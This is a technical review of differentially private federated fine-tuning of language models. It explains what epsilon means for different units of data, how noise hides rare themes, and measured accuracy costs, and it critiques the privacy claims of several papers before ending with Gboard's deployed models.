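A training method $M$ takes a dataset and, with some randomness, produces a model. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much one unit can change the probability of any result. Suppose a model trained without a client's data would complete that client's phone number one time in a million. Adding the data can raise this to about 2.7 times in a million with $\varepsilon = 1$, and to about 3,000 times in a million, or 0.3 per cent, with $\varepsilon = 8$. These are worst cases, and real leakage is usually much lower.

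$\delta$ is a small extra probability that the limit does not cover. It has to be well below one divided by the number of units. For example, a method that publishes all the conversations of one randomly chosen client out of 100 one time in a hundred, and otherwise ignores the data, would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.0001$.

Unlike LoRA or a clipped gradient without noise, a correct guarantee also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

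### One message, one person or one institution?

The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on the unit of data it protects. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), the unit is a passage of 512 tokens. Wang and colleagues, who generate synthetic text in a federation of institutions, protect one text sample at a time. Both guarantees are weaker for a person who contributes many units, because in the worst case the $\varepsilon$ values add up. Someone who mentions an illness in 50 separately protected messages has a guarantee of only $50\varepsilon$, which is practically no protection when $\varepsilon = 1$.

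User-level differential privacy treats everything on one client as a single unit. If the client is a person's phone, this hides whether the person took part.

If the client is a hospital, the same method hides whether the hospital took part. This protects a patient whose records are all in that hospital, but a patient with records in two hospitals gets a weaker guarantee of $2\varepsilon$. The method also hides everything the model could have learned from the hospital, and with only a handful of hospitals, the noise required would ruin the model. Protecting single records inside the hospital needs much less noise, but it leaves a patient with thirty notes exposed, and the hospital's speciality stays visible. To protect each patient, the hospital has to treat all of that patient's notes as one unit.

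Any of these boundaries is uncertain in text. Bossy and colleagues cite doubts about where a secret begins and ends in natural language, and earlier work that extracted personal details from privately trained models. A person's illness may also come up in their sister's chats, which belong to a different unit.

### One private round in numbers

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) trained the first language model with user-level privacy, using a variant of FedAvg. A round now has these steps:

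1. The server picks $n$ clients, and each trains as usual to get its update $\Delta_k$.
2. Each client clips its update to a maximum length $C$.
3. The server adds up the clipped updates, then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every parameter. The number $z$ is the noise multiplier.
4. The server divides by $n$ and adds the result to the shared model.

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \frac1n\Big(\sum_{k}\Delta_k\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\Big) + \mathcal N(0,\,z^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

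Clipping limits how much one client can contribute, and the noise is large enough to hide a contribution of that size. In this version, all clients count equally, regardless of how much text they have.

Take $C = 1$, $z = 1$ and a LoRA adapter with a million parameters. The noise on each parameter has standard deviation 1, so the whole noise vector has a length of about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$. Dividing by $n$ gives the noise in the average:

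| Clients in the round | Length of the noise | Average update if all clients agree | Average update if clients' updates are at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | at most 1 | at most 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | at most 1 | at most 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |

With 100 clients, the noise is ten times as long as the longest possible average update. Clients with unrelated themes are closer to the case in the last column, where the noise is 100 times as long as the average update.

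Comparing the length of the noise with the length of the update overstates how much the noise harms training. The noise is spread over a million directions, and with 100 clients its standard deviation in any one of them is only 0.01. Useful updates also tend to repeat from round to round and add up, while independent noise partly cancels. After 100 rounds, the sum of the useful updates could be 100 times as large as in one round, but the noise would be only ten times as large.

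Each round weakens the privacy guarantee, however. If all clients take part, one round at $z = 1$ gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.8 at $\delta = 0.0001$, and 100 such rounds give about 86. The usual solution is to sample a small random group of clients from a very large pool each round. The 2017 study sampled an average of 5,000 users per round for 4,980 rounds and reached $\varepsilon = 4.6$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ without losing accuracy, but used about 60 times as much computation. With a pool of 100 million users, the same computation would have given an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2.

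It also matters who adds the noise. If the server does, it still sees the clean updates, so the guarantee protects only against people who see the shared model. Clients that distrust the server can each add the full noise to their own updates, but then the average of 100 updates contains noise of length 100 instead of 10. With secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, each client can add noise with a tenth of the standard deviation, and the total noise is the same as if the server had added it.

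### Why rare themes disappear

Suppose $k$ of the $n$ clients in a round share a theme, their clipped updates all point in the same direction, and no other client moves the model that way. The average then moves by $kC/n$ in that direction, where the noise has standard deviation $zC/n$. The ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{kC/n}{zC/n} = \frac{k}{z}$$

The number of clients cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio. With $z = 1$, the signal from a theme that only one client has is no larger than the noise, and adding a thousand clients with other themes doesn't help. More rounds would raise the ratio, but they would also raise $\varepsilon$. No method can avoid this entirely, because the guarantee requires the model to come out nearly the same without that client. The model therefore can't learn much that appears only in that client's data.

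Clipping also tends to shrink the updates of clients with unusual text the most, because a model predicts unfamiliar text badly and so needs longer updates to fit it. A clipping threshold of $C = 1$ shortens an update of length 5 by 80 per cent, but leaves a client with ordinary text and an update of length 1 unaffected.

### Measurements of the unequal cost

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested differential privacy on a federated next-word model for Reddit with 80,000 users, 100 in each round. Overall accuracy was just over 18 per cent with or without privacy, but the private models needed two to three times as many rounds. They also used a smaller vocabulary and were less accurate for users who wrote with 500 to 1,000 different words. They were much more accurate for users with tiny vocabularies, whose posts consisted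 mostly of emojis and symbols that the researchers had replaced with one "unknown" token. Accuracy differed little for users with large vocabularies, which the theory does not predict.

The loss in quality was unequal even though the privacy protection was very weak. The paper's formula gives a noise multiplier of about 0.01, and $\varepsilon$ exceeded the researchers' target of 10.

They also trained a sentiment classifier on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. With $\varepsilon$ at 3.87 and 8.99, accuracy stayed almost perfect on the standard American English tweets, but it fell much further on the African-American English tweets than it did without privacy. The task was partly artificial because training converged too slowly at first, so the researchers added an emoji that revealed the sentiment to 90 per cent of the tweets. In an experiment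 on handwritten digits, they cut one digit to 500 examples. Accuracy on that digit was 97 per cent with ordinary training, 93 per cent with clipping alone and 77 per cent with clipping and noise. Accuracy on a common digit fell by one percentage point.

Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) found similar effects in pre-trained models. In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, they report that private fine-tuning can increase bias against protected groups, and that the effect depends on the mix of data as well as on $\varepsilon$.

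Ramesh and colleagues measured whether a privately trained model learns new facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI and science topics that were not in its original training data. The model then wrote articles on those topics from their titles alone, and an automatic checker counted the share of claims that the real article supported:

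| Model | AI products and related topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned, no privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned, $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, which were mostly new to the model, ordinary fine-tuning gained 4.8 points and private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 16$ gained 0.9. On science, where the model already knew many of the concepts, private fine-tuning gained 1.5 points, compared with 4.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. The gaps are small, and the difference between ordinary and private fine-tuning on AI topics was not statistically significant. Five graduate students who checked a sample of the AI articles also found fewer supported claims in the private model's text.

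In an experiment that varied how often a fact appeared in the training data, a model trained with differential privacy learned the fact only after several repetitions. At stricter privacy settings, it did not learn even facts that were repeated much more often. The private models generated false information instead of leaving the fact out. Knowledge from the original training survived almost unchanged, so the loss is in the knowledge the clients were supposed to add.

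The private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one on the same science topics but made more false claims, so a federation that checks only perplexity could miss the loss of accuracy. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) tuned five models on three corpora and found that under stronger privacy the models wrote texts that were at least 77 per cent shorter and at least 9 per cent less grammatical.

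### The private Fed-WildChat experiment

A 2024 result seems to contradict all of this. Ye and colleagues added noise to the updates of the 100 Fed-WildChat clients, each with ChatGPT conversations from one IP address. They reported user-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$ with almost no loss of quality. The model still beat local training at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and roughly matched it at $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

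The $\varepsilon$ does cover the whole run of 100 rounds. The trouble is the unit. The paper's appendix gives the noise each client adds as

$$\sigma = \frac{2\eta C}{m}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2qT\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate (0.00002), $m$ is the average number of samples per client (527), $q$ is the share of clients in each round (5 per cent), and $T$ is the number of rounds (100). At $\varepsilon = 1$, these values give $\sigma \approx 0.0000007\,C$. If $C$ is 1, the noise is almost 300 times smaller than the distance a weight could move in a round.

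The formula comes from *User-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2020). Despite its title, the paper's proof compares datasets that differ in one sample. The factor $2\eta C/m$ is the most that one sample out of $m$ can change a single training step that uses the client's whole dataset.

The clients in Fed-WildChat took ten steps per round with one sample in each, so one sample can change a step by up to $2\eta C$, which is 527 times what the formula assumes. A client's whole dataset can change all ten steps, which is about 5,300 times what the formula assumes. The noise is therefore too small to support the stated guarantee for one sample, and at this noise level the same formula would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 5,300 for a client's whole dataset.

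Meaningful protection for a whole client, at $\varepsilon = 1$ with five of 100 clients in each round, requires a noise multiplier of roughly 2. After averaging over the five clients, the noise across about eight million adapter parameters would have a norm more than a thousand times the largest possible norm of the average update.

The value $\varepsilon = 0.001$ can also be checked without a formula for the noise. If it held for each client, swapping all 100 clients for different ones could multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.1, so the model could have learned almost nothing from them.

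A second table in the appendix uses similar labels for the noise level $\sigma$ instead of $\varepsilon$, so a larger number in that table means more privacy. The score on MT-Bench, the set of general questions, was 4.69 without noise, 4.54 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1.69 at $\sigma = 1$. The scale of $\sigma$ is unclear, because noise of 0.1 on every adapter weight would be 500 times the distance a weight can move in a round and should have ruined the model.

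### Few clients, one theme each

Sarwar and Roy Dipta (2025), in *FedMentor*, studied three federated clients, each with a different kind of mental-health text: posts about stress, signs of interpersonal risk, and wellness. They gave the more sensitive themes smaller privacy budgets, from $\varepsilon = 2$ down to 0.5, and found that quality stayed within half a per cent of what it was without noise.

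The privacy budgets don't correspond to a real guarantee. The published algorithm adds noise without clipping the updates first, so nothing limits the size of a client's contribution, and the server reduces the noise whenever quality drops below a threshold. The federated models' quality was also so low without noise that adding it could reduce quality only slightly. After centralised training, the smallest model scored 13.3 on the stress data on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. It scored 3.1 after federated training without noise and 3.3 with noise.

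LoRA itself makes private training harder. If the server averages the two factors and adds noise $N_B$ and $N_A$ to them, their product becomes

$$(B+N_B)(A+N_A) = BA + N_BA + BN_A + N_BN_A$$

The noise in one factor multiplies everything in the other. Freezing $A$ removes the last two terms but limits what the adapter can learn. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) calls this a dilemma. Its method improved on earlier ones by up to 11.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

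### Synthetic text and votes

Institutions can also avoid repeated private training by producing synthetic text once and reusing it. In Wang and colleagues' method, clients with enough computing power fine-tune a generator with differential privacy, and the server uses it to write texts on each theme. For each theme, the other clients vote for the texts most similar to their own data and add noise to their votes. The server keeps mostly the texts with many votes. Voting takes one round and requires no training.

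They split 45,000 PubMed abstracts among 20 clients, two of which did the fine-tuning. The table shows how well a classifier trained on the synthetic abstracts recognised real ones about chemicals and drugs, depending on which themes the two clients held:

| Themes at the fine-tuning clients | No privacy | $\varepsilon = 8$ | No privacy, with votes | $\varepsilon = 8$, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
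| Persons, healthcare | 57.0% | 50.3% | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| Also diseases | 60.5% | 54.4% | 73.0% | 66.4% |
| Also chemicals and drugs | 69.8% | 63.4% | 75.5% | 70.5% |

Without votes, differential privacy lowered scores by between 6 and 7 points, whatever themes the two clients held. Missing the relevant theme lowered them by about twice as much. With votes, the loss from privacy rose from 5 points when the fine-tuning clients had the theme to 12 when they had only the two least related ones. Anatomy showed the same pattern but diseases showed the opposite, so the evidence that privacy lowers scores more for missing themes is mixed.

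The votes recovered most of the quality lost to privacy. But the guarantee covers only individual abstracts, and someone could still tell from a hospital's noisy counts per theme what it specialises in. The method also treats the list of themes as public.

### Private clustering of clients

Grouping similar clients should help rare themes, because a theme is no longer rare inside its group. But averaging over fewer clients increases the noise. Splitting 10,000 clients evenly into 100 groups makes the noise in each group's average 100 times larger.

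The server also has to form the groups without seeing noise-free updates. *Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning with Privacy-Preserving Initialization and Normality-Driven Aggregation* (Xu, Mehmood and colleagues, 2026 conference paper) presents a method called PINA. Each sampled client trains a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, keeps only the largest changes, adds noise and sends the result. The server uses these results to create starting models for the groups. Each client then picks the group model that fits its data best and sends a clipped, noised update under secure aggregation.

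In a simulation with 10,000 clients, PINA improved accuracy by up to about 3 per cent at $\varepsilon = 2$ on each of three image datasets. The clients fell into only two or four groups, and in two of the datasets the researchers created the groups by rotating the images, which divides clients more cleanly than the subjects of their chats would.

A group that few clients choose gets a much smaller combined update, so PINA scales it back up. This speeds up training, but it enlarges the noise by the same factor, so the ratio of update to noise stays the same.

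### What Gboard needs to make it work

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is the clearest example of private federated training in everyday use. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that suggest the next word or rank candidate words. At least 6,500 devices take part in each round, and the noise multiplier is 7. Phones can train only while charging and on an unmetered connection, so the server can't draw a truly random sample. Gboard's training method, DP-FTRL, doesn't need one because it adds noise to the running total of all updates, so the noise from one round partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds. A timer on each phone also limits how often it takes part.

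In an experiment on several languages, training with 500 devices and a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same quality as training with 6,500 devices and a multiplier of 7. The ratio of noise to devices is nearly the same in both runs, so the average is about equally noisy, but the larger run protects each person far better.

Gboard trains a separate model for each language and region, which is a division by theme of a kind. These are four of the seven models that rank candidate words, with $\delta = 10^{-10}$:

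| Language and region | Estimated devices | Rounds | Most rounds per device | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, Russia | 6.6 million | 870 | 3 | 5.13 |
| French, France | 2.8 million | 1,300 | 4 | 7.31 |
| German, Germany | 3.2 million | 1,170 | 5 | 9.01 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 430 | 7 | 9.56 |

The model for Portugal has the weakest privacy guarantee even though it trained for the fewest rounds, because the server had to use the same phones more often. An $\varepsilon$ of 9.56 allows a worst-case factor of about 14,000.

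For American English, the next-word model trained with differential privacy did about as well as the earlier neural model trained without it. Users picked 0.39 per cent fewer of its suggestions, but its accuracy was 0.11 per cent higher. The privacy guarantee applies to each device, so someone with a phone and a tablet counts twice. The server adds the noise, and only two of the models also used secure aggregation.

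Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, expect secure server hardware to play a larger part as Gboard adopts generative AI. For a chat assistant, finding thousands of phones in every round that can each train an adapter on top of a model with billions of parameters is a bigger obstacle than the size of the update. Gboard's keyboard models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, which is not much smaller than a rank-16 adapter for Llama 2.
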